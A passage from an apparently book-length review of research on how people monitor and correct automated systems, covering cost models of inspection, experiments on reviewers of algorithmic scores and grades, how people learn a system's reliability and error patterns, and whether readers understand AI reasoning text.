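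Human monitors are usually judged against an ideal monitor, who looks as often as the failure rate and the time and effort of looking justify. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe models in which attention depends on the expected value of information and the time and effort needed to get it. Some theorists conclude from these models that checking a reliable machine less is adaptive.

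Suppose that one in 500 of the chocolate moulds a machine passes has a fault. An inspector who searches a faulty mould finds the fault half the time, each search costs €0.05 in wages, and a fault that reaches a customer costs €10. Searching all 500 moulds would cost €25 and save €5 on average, so the inspector should leave them alone, even though this guarantees that every machine miss gets through. In general, a search is worthwhile if

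p × s × L > k

where p is the chance that an unmarked item is faulty, s the chance that a search finds the fault, L the loss it would prevent and k the cost of searching. If the machine deteriorates until one mould in 50 is faulty, the same searches save €50 and become worthwhile. They also become worthwhile if the fault is a splinter of glass that would cost €1,000.

Some failures continue until someone notices them, as when a controller stops working. The ideal monitor then has to choose how long to wait between looks. If a look costs k, failures occur λ times an hour and an unnoticed failure costs c per hour, then looking every T hours costs k/T per hour. A failure lasts T/2 hours on average before the next look, which adds λcT/2 per hour. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal:

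T = √(2k / λc)

Suppose each look at the machine costs €1, the machine fails once every 100 hours on average, and an unnoticed failure loses €200 an hour. The ideal monitor then looks once an hour. If failures become four times rarer, once every two hours is enough. Someone who follows the ideal schedule can therefore leave a failure unnoticed for 40 minutes without having made a mistake.

This standard helps explain why people catch fewer misses than false alarms. In the second experiment with the letters, the machine that was right 90% of the time left 48 pictures without a box, and only four of these contained a T. Searching all 48 would have taken about four minutes, at the average of five seconds per picture in the experiment without boxes, and revealed perhaps three Ts. Participants received a flat $2 and no feedback, so they had little to gain by searching. But checking the letter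 inside a box takes only a moment, and the ideal monitor would nearly always do it, so the people who accepted repeated false alarms are harder to excuse than those who overlooked the misses.

Breast screening is different because missing a cancer is so harmful that a full search can be worthwhile even if the AI rarely misses one. The test with ten readers still exaggerates how misleading the lack of an AI flag would be in practice, because 14 of the 20 cases the AI had treated as clear were cancers. In ordinary screening, nearly all such cases are healthy. The drop from 71% to 39% suggests how strongly the lack of a flag can influence a reader, but it cannot be used to estimate how many cancers a clinic would miss.

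The people watching three displays did not behave like ideal monitors either. Under the formula, if the displays' failures had lasted until someone looked and had all been equally serious, an ideal monitor would have looked at the worst display about 2.4 times as often as the best. The people looked at all three about equally often, which would make sense only if they did not know which display was the worst.

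## Reviewing scores, grades and labels produced by an algorithm

Schools, employers and public agencies often use software to produce scores that a person then approves or changes. The reviewer can see every output, so they don't have to search as a radiologist does for an unmarked tumour. But reviewers have limited time, and slightly wrong scores usually do less harm than badly wrong ones, so a reviewer who fixed the worst errors and ignored the small ones would be doing the job well.

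### The size of the error

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people correct the worst errors. They recruited 292 people in Zurich, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had done in a national maths test. Participants gave each prediction as a percentile, where a student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of those tested. They saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject, their family's economic status and how many of their friends were not going to college.

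Participants also received a recommended percentile for each of 20 students, either from a statistical model or from another person who had seen the same nine facts. The researchers selected human recommendations that never differed from the model's by more than two percentiles. They told participants that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group of 108 people had to accept the recommendations. The other 184 saw each recommendation already filled in and could submit or change it. Nobody learned the true results during the task, and accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs.

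The reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, but their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly worse than the average error of 17.4 for the people who could not change any. The reviewers were also more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

Sele and Chugunova classed the quarter of recommendations furthest from the true result as large errors, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Reviewers changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the rest. Their changes to large errors averaged 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for smaller ones. A change of 9.6 percentiles in the right direction would still leave a 26-percentile error at more than 16.

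Sele and Chugunova conclude that reviewers fail as an "emergency brake". This is true of their experiment, but the reviewers had almost no way of recognising a large error. Let a be the student's actual percentile, m the recommendation, and e the best prediction anyone could make from the nine facts. Then

a − m = (a − e) + (e − m)

Someone who sees only the nine facts can correct e − m, the part of the error that comes from using those facts badly. The rest, a − e, comes from what the profile leaves out, such as an inspiring teacher or a sleepless night before the test. The largest total errors probably belong mostly to students whose results would have surprised anyone. The apartment with three bathrooms was a fairer test because people could see on the screen what was unusual about it.

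Reviewers corrected large errors less than small ones, although they would be expected to treat the two alike if they could not see how large an error was. They were also less likely to change very low recommendations (below the 42nd percentile) and very high ones (above about the 65th). An extreme recommendation tends to come from a profile in which most of the facts point the same way, which gives a reviewer little reason to disagree. If several of the large errors fell on such profiles, that could explain the difference. It could also be due to chance. Everyone saw the same 20 students, and only about five of them had large errors, so one or two unusual profiles could produce a difference of four percentage points. The significance tests allow for differences between participants but not for the small number of profiles.

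A reviewer who starts from the machine's number can also anchor on it and stop well short of the truth. Averaging with fixed weights, as described in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, has a similar effect. Suppose the model recommends 60 and a reviewer looking at the same facts would have said 66. With equal weights, the reviewer writes 63. This is an improvement if the student's actual score is 65, but if it is 30, the error grows from 30 points to 33. The reviewer makes the same change in both cases because it depends only on how much he or she disagrees with the model.

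Random changes also worsen good recommendations more than they improve bad ones. If a recommendation is off by 5 percentiles and someone moves it by 11 in a random direction, it ends up off by 6 or 16, an average of 11. If it is off by 30, the same change leaves it off by 19 or 41, still an average of 30. The reviewers' changes were probably better than random, but this helps explain how so many changes could reduce accuracy.

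Bias is another serious fault that can be hard to see in a single case, because any one recommendation may look reasonable even when the error across many decisions is large. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. People showed little bias without recommendations, but they followed severely biased ones about 90% of the time.

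### The source label

Reviewers may hesitate to overrule a score even when they can see the right answer, and their readiness to do so can depend on who they think produced the score. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment on this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's field, a checklist that marked each of five elements right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the grade at random to a colleague or an AI grading system, and the teacher then gave their own grade.

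The suggested grade was always 5. This was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four of the five elements right and deserved an 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had only one right and deserved a 2. The researchers measured the difference between the teacher's grade and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 points in either version.

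| | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Grade too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The suggested grade was wrong by 3 points, and the researchers report that the error left after correction was 22% larger with the AI label (confidence interval about 8% to 36%). They divided a difference of 0.30 points, adjusted for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, by the average error left in a colleague's grade. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Both estimates are reasonable because the labels were random. The effect is modest in absolute terms, at 0.2 or 0.3 points of the original 3-point error.

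An average gap also doesn't show how many teachers left the grade alone. The average gap would be 1.5 if half of a group kept the incorrect 5 and the other half gave an 8. It would also be 1.5 if everyone gave a 6.5, although every teacher would then have changed the grade.

The label made no significant difference for lenient grades, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. When both versions were analysed together, the label's effect differed significantly between them, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters. Teachers also ended up further from the fair grade in the lenient version, whoever they thought had given the 5. Many teachers may simply dislike giving a 2, so this doesn't necessarily mean they deferred to the suggested grade. No group graded the same work without a suggestion, so the experiment did not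 measure how much of any gap the suggestion caused.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that an AI label protects harsh grades but not lenient ones because people see strictness, but not leniency, as a sign of competence in an AI. To test such explanations, the researchers asked teachers to rate the original grader's ability, fairness, responsibility, intentions and reasoning. They attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately.

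The ratings do not fit well with the explanation that teachers deferred to the AI because the label made it seem more able. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when it was harsh, though by a smaller margin than when it was lenient. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou on this contradiction: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Teachers also gave the ratings after grading the work, so some may have rated the grader as competent because they had just left its grade in place. The experiment is good evidence that the label mattered, but much weaker evidence about why.

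The effect was largest, at 0.44 to 0.53 points, among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. It was small and not significant among groups such as older teachers and science teachers. The groups with the largest effects include the people a school might choose to supervise an AI grader. The researchers warn that the confidence intervals for some groups overlap, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

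All of the suggested grades were wrong, so catches cannot be compared with false alarms to separate sensitivity from the criterion. But the checklist made the fair grade easy to work out, and teachers saw the same checklist with both labels, so the label probably made them less willing to object rather than less able to see the error. The same team has registered a follow-up trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI grades from bad ones.

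Other experiments suggest that the effect of an AI label varies. In the percentile experiment, reviewers were equally likely to change a recommendation whether it came from a person or the model. When they changed one, they moved a person's by about 0.9 percentiles more than the model's, a tiny difference. In the breast-screening study with two readers, the second reader was better at overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague.

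### The effort of correcting

Features of the task can also affect whether a reviewer rejects an output. In many systems, approving an output takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right answer, giving a reason or asking a supervisor. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work discourages corrections.

The 2,784 participants, all living in the United States, checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. A statement above each table gave the emissions for a particular year and category "according to the AI", and participants judged whether this label was correct. The researchers had written the labels themselves and modelled the errors on mistakes language models had made with similar tables. Half of the participants could reject a label with one click, while the other half also had to type in the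 right value.

People who had to type the value rejected fewer labels than people who only had to click. They missed more of the wrong labels, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Overall, they judged 68% of the labels correctly, compared with 66% for those who clicked. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

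The extra work therefore seems to have raised people's criterion for objecting without reducing their sensitivity to errors. The researchers scored each person on seven labels, of which four were wrong and three were right. With that mixture, accuracy could stay the same only if the rate of false objections fell by more than the rate of missed errors rose. People may have been less willing to make the effort, as the researchers suggest, but the requirement may also have worked as a check. Someone who thinks a figure looks wrong, looks in the table for a better one and finds the same figure there will withdraw the objection.

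Whether it is harmful to make reviewers correct the labels they reject depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false objection. If it is much worse, even a slight reluctance to reject labels matters. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether the labels are right and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody can save work by approving a label.

Some professionals reject an algorithm's recommendation even when that takes more effort than accepting it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the score's recommendation when the score misestimated the risk, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the reviewers in Zurich, they presumably had evidence the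 algorithm didn't use, such as the caller's account. They also had more at stake than the participants who were paid a couple of pounds to check emissions tables.

### First impressions and other cues

Beck and colleagues also expected people to judge the AI by its first few answers. The first three labels were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven labels in a random order. If early impressions last, participants who began with correct labels should have missed more of the later errors, and those who began with wrong ones should have objected more often.

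Whether the first three labels were right or wrong had no meaningful effect on how many later errors people missed or how many correct labels they rejected. The researchers suggest that people either checked each label afresh or held beliefs about AI that were too strong for three examples to change. The design may also have weakened the effect. Wrong labels can lower people's trust in the AI only if people notice the errors, and many probably accepted at least one of the three. Everyone had also practised on one correct and one incorrect example, so even people who began with three correct labels knew that the AI made mistakes. Reviewers who have seen a system succeed for months might still respond differently from people who have seen it label three tables.

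The kind of error mattered much more. People rejected 82% of labels with a misprint or an invented number, such as one with two digits confused, and 77% of those that gave a real figure from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% of labels that broke one of the rules about which figures count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. People were best at using mismatches between the label and the table to detect errors. They had to understand what the table was measuring to catch a figure that was in the right place but of the wrong kind.

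People without this knowledge could also reject a correct label. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct label from a BlackBerry report, which required knowing that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Effort does not explain these results either. People spent about 55 seconds on a label whether they judged it correctly or not, and a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, much like the prize in the calculator experiments.

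People's existing views of AI were the strongest predictor of their performance. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view rejected more labels, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Four in seven labels were wrong, which gave an advantage to people who rejected labels readily, so sceptics may not be better reviewers when errors are rarer.

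The reluctant and quick reviewers from the first section are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but which of them judges more outputs correctly depends on how many are wrong. If four outputs in seven are wrong, the reluctant reviewer judges 73% correctly and the quick one 77%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the reluctant reviewer judges 88.5% correctly and the quick one 61.5%. Some of the sceptics' advantage may therefore come from a lower criterion that happened to suit this task, and that criterion could put them at a disadvantage with a more accurate AI.

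### Experts who scored the work first

Reviewers did better in a study of EduPanel, an AI system that scores teaching videos on aspects such as factual accuracy, pacing and the use of examples. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. They first watched 12 videos and scored each on ten aspects, from 1 to 5, without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

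The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. After discarding eight doubtful cases, they had 26 planted errors, nine too generous and 17 too critical. They compared these with 80 correct scores, meaning unaltered scores within one point of a reference score. The experts gave the planted errors an average agreement rating of 2.73 and the correct scores 3.85.

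How well the experts could tell the two kinds of score apart depends on how much the ratings overlap, as well as on these averages. The researchers therefore report the area under the curve (AUC), which the lie-detection study also used. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. If a rating of 3 also counts, both figures go up. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. Here the AUC is the chance that a planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a correct score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

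The experts' AUC, which measures sensitivity across all cut-offs and so does not depend on the criterion, was 0.77. The formulas from the first section convert a catch rate of 44% with 10% false alarms into a d' of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, that d' implies an AUC of about 0.79, close to the reported figure. The experts could tell many wrong scores from right ones, but they were reluctant to object, and at this cut-off they let more than half of the planted errors pass.

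Unlike the reviewers in Zurich, they were better at catching larger errors. They caught 29% of planted scores that were two points from the original, 41% of those three points away and 55% of those four points away. They also caught more generous errors (51%) than critical ones (40%). This would be consistent with people mistaking harshness for rigour, but there were few errors of either kind, and the two kinds may have differed in other ways.

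Dong and colleagues remark that the experts often recognised a bad score without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Because the experts had already scored the videos themselves, leaving a rating unchanged was not a sign of failure. Someone who had given a video a 4 and then saw the AI give it a 1 could reject the AI's score by keeping the 4. In the percentile experiment, by contrast, doing nothing meant accepting the machine's number.

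The video experts may have done better mainly because of this difference in procedure. They had their own score to compare with the AI's, so a large error showed up as a large disagreement. The percentile reviewers and the Greek teachers had not recorded a judgement of their own when they saw the suggested number. The video experts also had to say how far they agreed with each score, which made checking an explicit part of the task, and they were told in the instructions that the assistant could be wrong.

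The errors were also easier to find. The researchers kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, and discarded cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where finding the error required outside knowledge. By contrast, many of Sele and Chugunova's large errors were probably impossible to predict from the profile. The AI's reasons may also have helped the experts. Dong and colleagues describe replacing the AI's scores but do not mention rewriting its reasons. If the reasons stayed the same, an expert could have noticed praise beside a score of 1 without judging the video.

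Better information cannot be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers had a checklist that made the fair grade plain. But the teachers may not have done much worse than the experts. They closed roughly half of the three-point gap in the harsh version, and the researchers did not record whether the teachers noticed the error. The teachers' results measure correction and the experts' agreement ratings measure detection, so these figures don't show which group did better. None of the studies varied the possible causes one at a time, for instance by having some experts score the videos first and others see the AI's scores immediately.

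The subjectivity of the task probably made the planted errors harder for the experts to catch. Their first-round scores agreed only moderately with one another, and someone who thinks a video deserves a 2 has no reason to object to a planted 2. But the researchers also excluded from the comparison six larger mistakes that the AI made on its own, each more than one point from the reference score. A reviewer at work would face mistakes like these, which may be harder to catch than planted ones because the AI's reasons would support the wrong score.

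## What supervisors learn about the system they check

People who check the same system for months can learn how often it is right, which cases it gets wrong, and how it works. A claims handler who reviews a program's estimates for car repairs might know that nine in ten are right, that the wrong ones are often for cars hit from behind, and that the program works from photographs, so it cannot price damage hidden under a bumper.

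Knowing how often the program is right helps the handler set a criterion, but it cannot show which estimates are wrong, because the figure is the same for every claim. Knowing where the program fails helps the handler identify suspect claims, so it should raise sensitivity. Knowing how the program works can also reveal failures nobody has seen yet, such as with a flooded car that looks fine in photographs.

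### How often the system is right

In three experiments at the University of Western Australia, Hutchinson and colleagues had students classify ships on a map with the help of automated advice. After each of 120 or 160 ships, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right. In most groups, the reliability of the advice changed without warning, for instance from 95% to 55%.

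Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed the estimates of 240 of these students to find out which learning rule described them best. One of the simplest candidates was the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone thinks a system is right 80% of the time and learns at a rate of 0.2. After one error, the estimate falls to 0.80 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.64. If the system had been right, the estimate would have risen only to 0.84. Recent outcomes count for more than old ones. At this rate, an outcome from ten outputs ago has about a tenth the weight of the latest one.

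Any single learning rate is a compromise between adjusting quickly and keeping the estimate stable. At a rate of 0.03, a person needs about 23 outputs to close half the gap between their estimate and the system's new reliability after a change. At 0.35, they need only two, but their estimate fluctuates even when the reliability is constant. For a system that is always 75% reliable, the estimate would typically be off by about 20 percentage points.

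The rule that fitted best overall combines two rates. It assumes that people keep a slow and a fast estimate at the same time and normally use the slow one. If the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that the system has changed, people switch to the fast one. In one typical group, the average fitted rates were 0.03 and 0.35 and the threshold was 0.31. With those values, someone who starts at 0.80 would respond like this:

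| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| After one error | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| After a second error | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| After a correct output | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The two-rate rule fitted best in seven of the eight groups, and one unusual participant caused the exception. But the rule describes groups better than individuals. Among the students whose answers clearly favoured one rule, it fitted best for 17% to 48%, depending on the group. The single-rate delta rule fitted some of the others better, and some seemed to change their estimates only occasionally, in large steps. In a group where reliability dropped briefly from 90% to 70%, 47% showed no sign of learning. Hardly anyone gave every past outcome equal weight, which would be the right approach for a system that never changes.

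Giving recent errors extra weight makes sense if failures come in runs, as they do when a sensor breaks. In these experiments, though, errors fell more or less at random between changes in reliability, so one error was almost no help in predicting whether the next output would be wrong. A monitor who gives recent errors extra weight will sometimes become suspicious of a reliable system just because two errors happened to fall close together.

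Other studies suggest that people's impressions of reliability are inaccurate. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and so take each error too seriously. Trust questionnaires can fail to detect changes in reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), people whose automation became more reliable reported about as much trust in it as those whose automation became less reliable.

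Even an accurate impression of a system's reliability may do little to help people detect its errors. Gegoff and colleagues found that people trusted highly reliable automation more than less reliable automation and accepted its correct advice more often, but they rejected wrong advice from both about equally often.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

The students in the ship experiments always learned whether the advice had been right, but many monitors do not. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Monitors who count only the errors they notice will also overestimate a system's accuracy. If the system is right 80% of the time and they catch half of its errors, it will seem right 90% of the time.

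People without feedback seem to judge a system by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure of the answer. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 participants to predict whether speed daters had wanted to see their date again. For each case, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer, but never learned the correct one. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases. Lu and Yin wrote the predictions of three models so that each was right on 14 of these cases but agreed with most people on 8, 14 or 20. All participants then saw the same predictions for ten cases about which people tended to be unsure.

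In these last ten cases, participants whose model had agreed with them more often were more willing to give up their own answer for the model's. The difference between participants with the most and the least agreeable models was about half a standard deviation. People also thought the agreeable model was more accurate, and they followed it more even when it was wrong.

Whether agreement is a good guide depends on how often people are right when they feel sure. Let h be the person's accuracy on those cases and m the machine's. If there are two possible answers and the person and the machine err independently, then

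agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

Someone who is right 95% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate machine on 86% of cases, so agreement is a fair guide to the machine's accuracy. Someone who is right only 70% of the time will agree with the same machine on 66% of cases, and may mistake their own errors for the machine's and conclude that it is not very accurate.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. On six of Lu and Yin's first 20 cases, most people were confident but wrong. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed on only eight cases got all six right, but was wrong on six others that the majority got right. People relied most on the first model, which could not correct any of the majority's mistakes, and least on the second, which could have corrected them all. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because a monitor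 who shares a machine's mistakes has no reason to object to them.

People seem to drop this shortcut once they are told how accurate the model is. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. Participants given the higher figure then relied on the model more, and how often it had agreed with them no longer made a clear difference.

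A third experiment, again without feedback, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Feeling sure when they disagreed with the model made people rely on it less, but only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts one of the few things they are sure of. The experiment's result is less secure than the others because the researchers left out about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

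### Which cases the system gets wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. For example, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital might be wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. A doctor who knew this could overrule it for those patients and accept its other predictions.

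To study how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which a program called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so players could not judge the objects themselves. Players could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to find the right answer for no gain or loss. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, and players could do well only by learning when it failed.

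Bansal and colleagues describe how one player learned that Marvin, an automated system, was always wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player started rejecting Marvin's answers about small red circles but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones, and lost money on those too. The player took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant.

Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

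Learning also depended on whether Marvin was always right about other objects. If it was, players gradually learned to make the best choice, even when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem category. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the problem category and 15% of everything else, only about half of the players made the best choice, and they hardly improved. The payoffs may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's answer outside the problem category earned an average of just 1 cent, so players who rejected everything lost very little.

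The experiment probably overstates how well people learn, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 players in each group and gave players feedback after every round. But the players had no knowledge of their own to draw on, whereas a doctor might guess why a model fails for certain patients and look for similar cases.

These results mean that a system that fails in one recognisable situation is easier to supervise than an equally accurate one whose failures are scattered. Very reliable systems also give people few errors to learn from. The apartment model had a fairly simple weakness, homes with too many bathrooms for their size, but participants saw no such home during practice, so they could not have learned about this weakness from experience.

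Knowledge of an error boundary can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier work on software updates, which found that replacing a system with a more accurate one can make people perform worse if the new system fails in cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

### Predicting what an algorithm will do

Researchers often test whether people know how a system works by asking them to predict its output, as in the apartment experiments, which measured simulation error. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can predict an algorithm's output if, and only if, the algorithm meets three conditions.

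The algorithm must be available, meaning that the concept it uses comes readily to mind. People looking at a social media feed will think of likes, but probably not of commas. The algorithm must also be compact, meaning that its behaviour fits a single idea. Likes, views and reposts can be combined into "engagement", but likes, rudeness and recency don't fit one idea. Finally, it must be aligned, meaning that it applies the concept as the person would. A person and an algorithm will pick the same post as the newest, but they may pick different ones as the funniest.

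Popowski and colleagues tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms that ranked political posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, without being told how it worked, and then practised predicting which of two posts it would rank higher. They received feedback during practice but not on the predictions that followed. In those later predictions, they were right 85% of the time if the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time if it did not, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right about 80% of the time on even the hardest to predict of the five algorithms that met the conditions, and 62% of the time on the easiest of the other twenty.

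The complexity of the computation had little effect on whether people could predict a ranking. They could predict a large language model's ranking of posts by writing quality, but not a ranking by the share of punctuation marks that were commas.

Part of this result is true almost by definition, since an algorithm that does what a person expects is predictable. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met each condition, and some of the others were contrived, such as one that ranked posts by the share of odd digits in their engagement figures. The more informative finding is that meeting only one or two of the conditions helped so little.

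### Prediction without understanding

Some participants predicted an algorithm's rankings well but were wrong about how it worked. When it ranked posts by likes, many thought that replies, reposts or views also mattered. Each of these put the test posts in the same order as likes did, so any of them would have given the right answer. One participant got 87% right by ranking shorter posts higher, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three conditions.

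People's mistakes often came from the most obvious cues. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used likes, replies or similar figures. Others added features to their theory after each wrong prediction, without saying how the features combined. Such a theory can explain almost any ranking afterwards, so it is hard to disprove, but it is little use for predicting the next one.

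A wrong theory of a system can predict its behavior well until an unusual case comes along. Someone who thinks a feed ranks posts by replies will misjudge a post with thousands of likes and no replies. Monitors often most need to know what the system will do in unusual cases, so a test that uses only typical cases can overstate how well people understand it.

People can also predict a system's output without thinking about the system, by doing the task themselves. Suppose someone who always recognises spam predicts a spam filter's decisions by judging whether each message is spam. If the filter is right 95% of the time, this person will predict 95% of its decisions but none of its mistakes. Their high score results from the filter's accuracy, so it isn't evidence that they know when the filter fails.

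A person can predict a wrong output and still correct it too little, as people who knew the apartment model's formula did with the three-bathroom home. To detect an error, a monitor also needs some independent idea of the right answer.

Being able to predict a system's behaviour helps somewhat with monitoring, since an unexpected output is a good reason to look more closely. But Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that detecting errors is a different task from predicting behaviour, and often requires knowing how the algorithm works internally.

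### Feeling able to predict a system

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) compared how well people could predict a system with how well they felt they could. The system judged whether a restaurant review was positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It could not handle some negations, so it called "Wasn't good..." positive. The researchers showed 200 people 20 of its judgements, half of them wrong, and then asked them to predict its judgements of new sentences. Some participants also saw which words had influenced each judgement, either highlighted in the text or shown in a bar chart.

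How well people felt they could predict the system had almost no simple correlation with how well they actually did (r = 0.05). People felt the system was more predictable when they saw highlighting than when they saw bar charts, although both gave the same information and neither measurably improved their predictions. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions became less accurate, but they felt just as able to make them.

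Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the system. An earlier experiment supports this explanation. It used an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, so people had no opinion of their own about the right answer. How predictable they found the system did depend on how consistent it was and how many examples they had seen.

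People who trusted the review system more were worse at predicting its answers, after adjustment for their other ratings and the version they had used. This is a correlation, so it does not show that trust made people careless. Perhaps those who trusted the system most had overlooked how many of the 20 examples were wrong, and then predicted sensible answers where it would make mistakes. Either way, a supervisor who calls a system trustworthy and easy to predict may still know little about its failures.

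### Reading an AI's reasoning

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. A supervisor might read this text to learn how a model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such text influenced later ones.

The researchers used reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 simple maths problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest of the preceding text and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off random variation in the model's output so that only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the deleted one had influenced it.

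Levy and colleagues gave 80 university graduates 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences and asked which one, if deleted, would change a later sentence. Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin after the deletion. They chose correctly 29% of the time, and nobody scored above 48%. Random guessing would have scored 25%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background. The most popular answer was right on only about 40% of the questions.

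One problem concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one of the four options restated the problem, including the 60 metres. The correct answer was another option, in which the model wrote that it would break the problem down step by step. The model could still find the distance in the original problem if the restatement was missing, but it began the next sentence differently when the remark about breaking the problem down was removed.

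The test may understate how well people follow the logic of a text. In the example, a reader who picks the sentence containing the 60 metres has correctly identified what supports the statement, but the question was about what caused the model to write it at that point. People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 21% on Qwen-3's. The second score is below the rate for guessing, which suggests that people chose wrong sentences because those sentences looked relevant.

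Levy and colleagues conclude that supervisors should not take reasoning text at face value as an account of how a model works. The text may still help supervisors find mistakes, since a reader can spot a faulty sum without knowing which earlier sentence led the model to write it. The experiment did not test this, because the models had solved all of the problems correctly.

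## Warning people that the system makes mistakes

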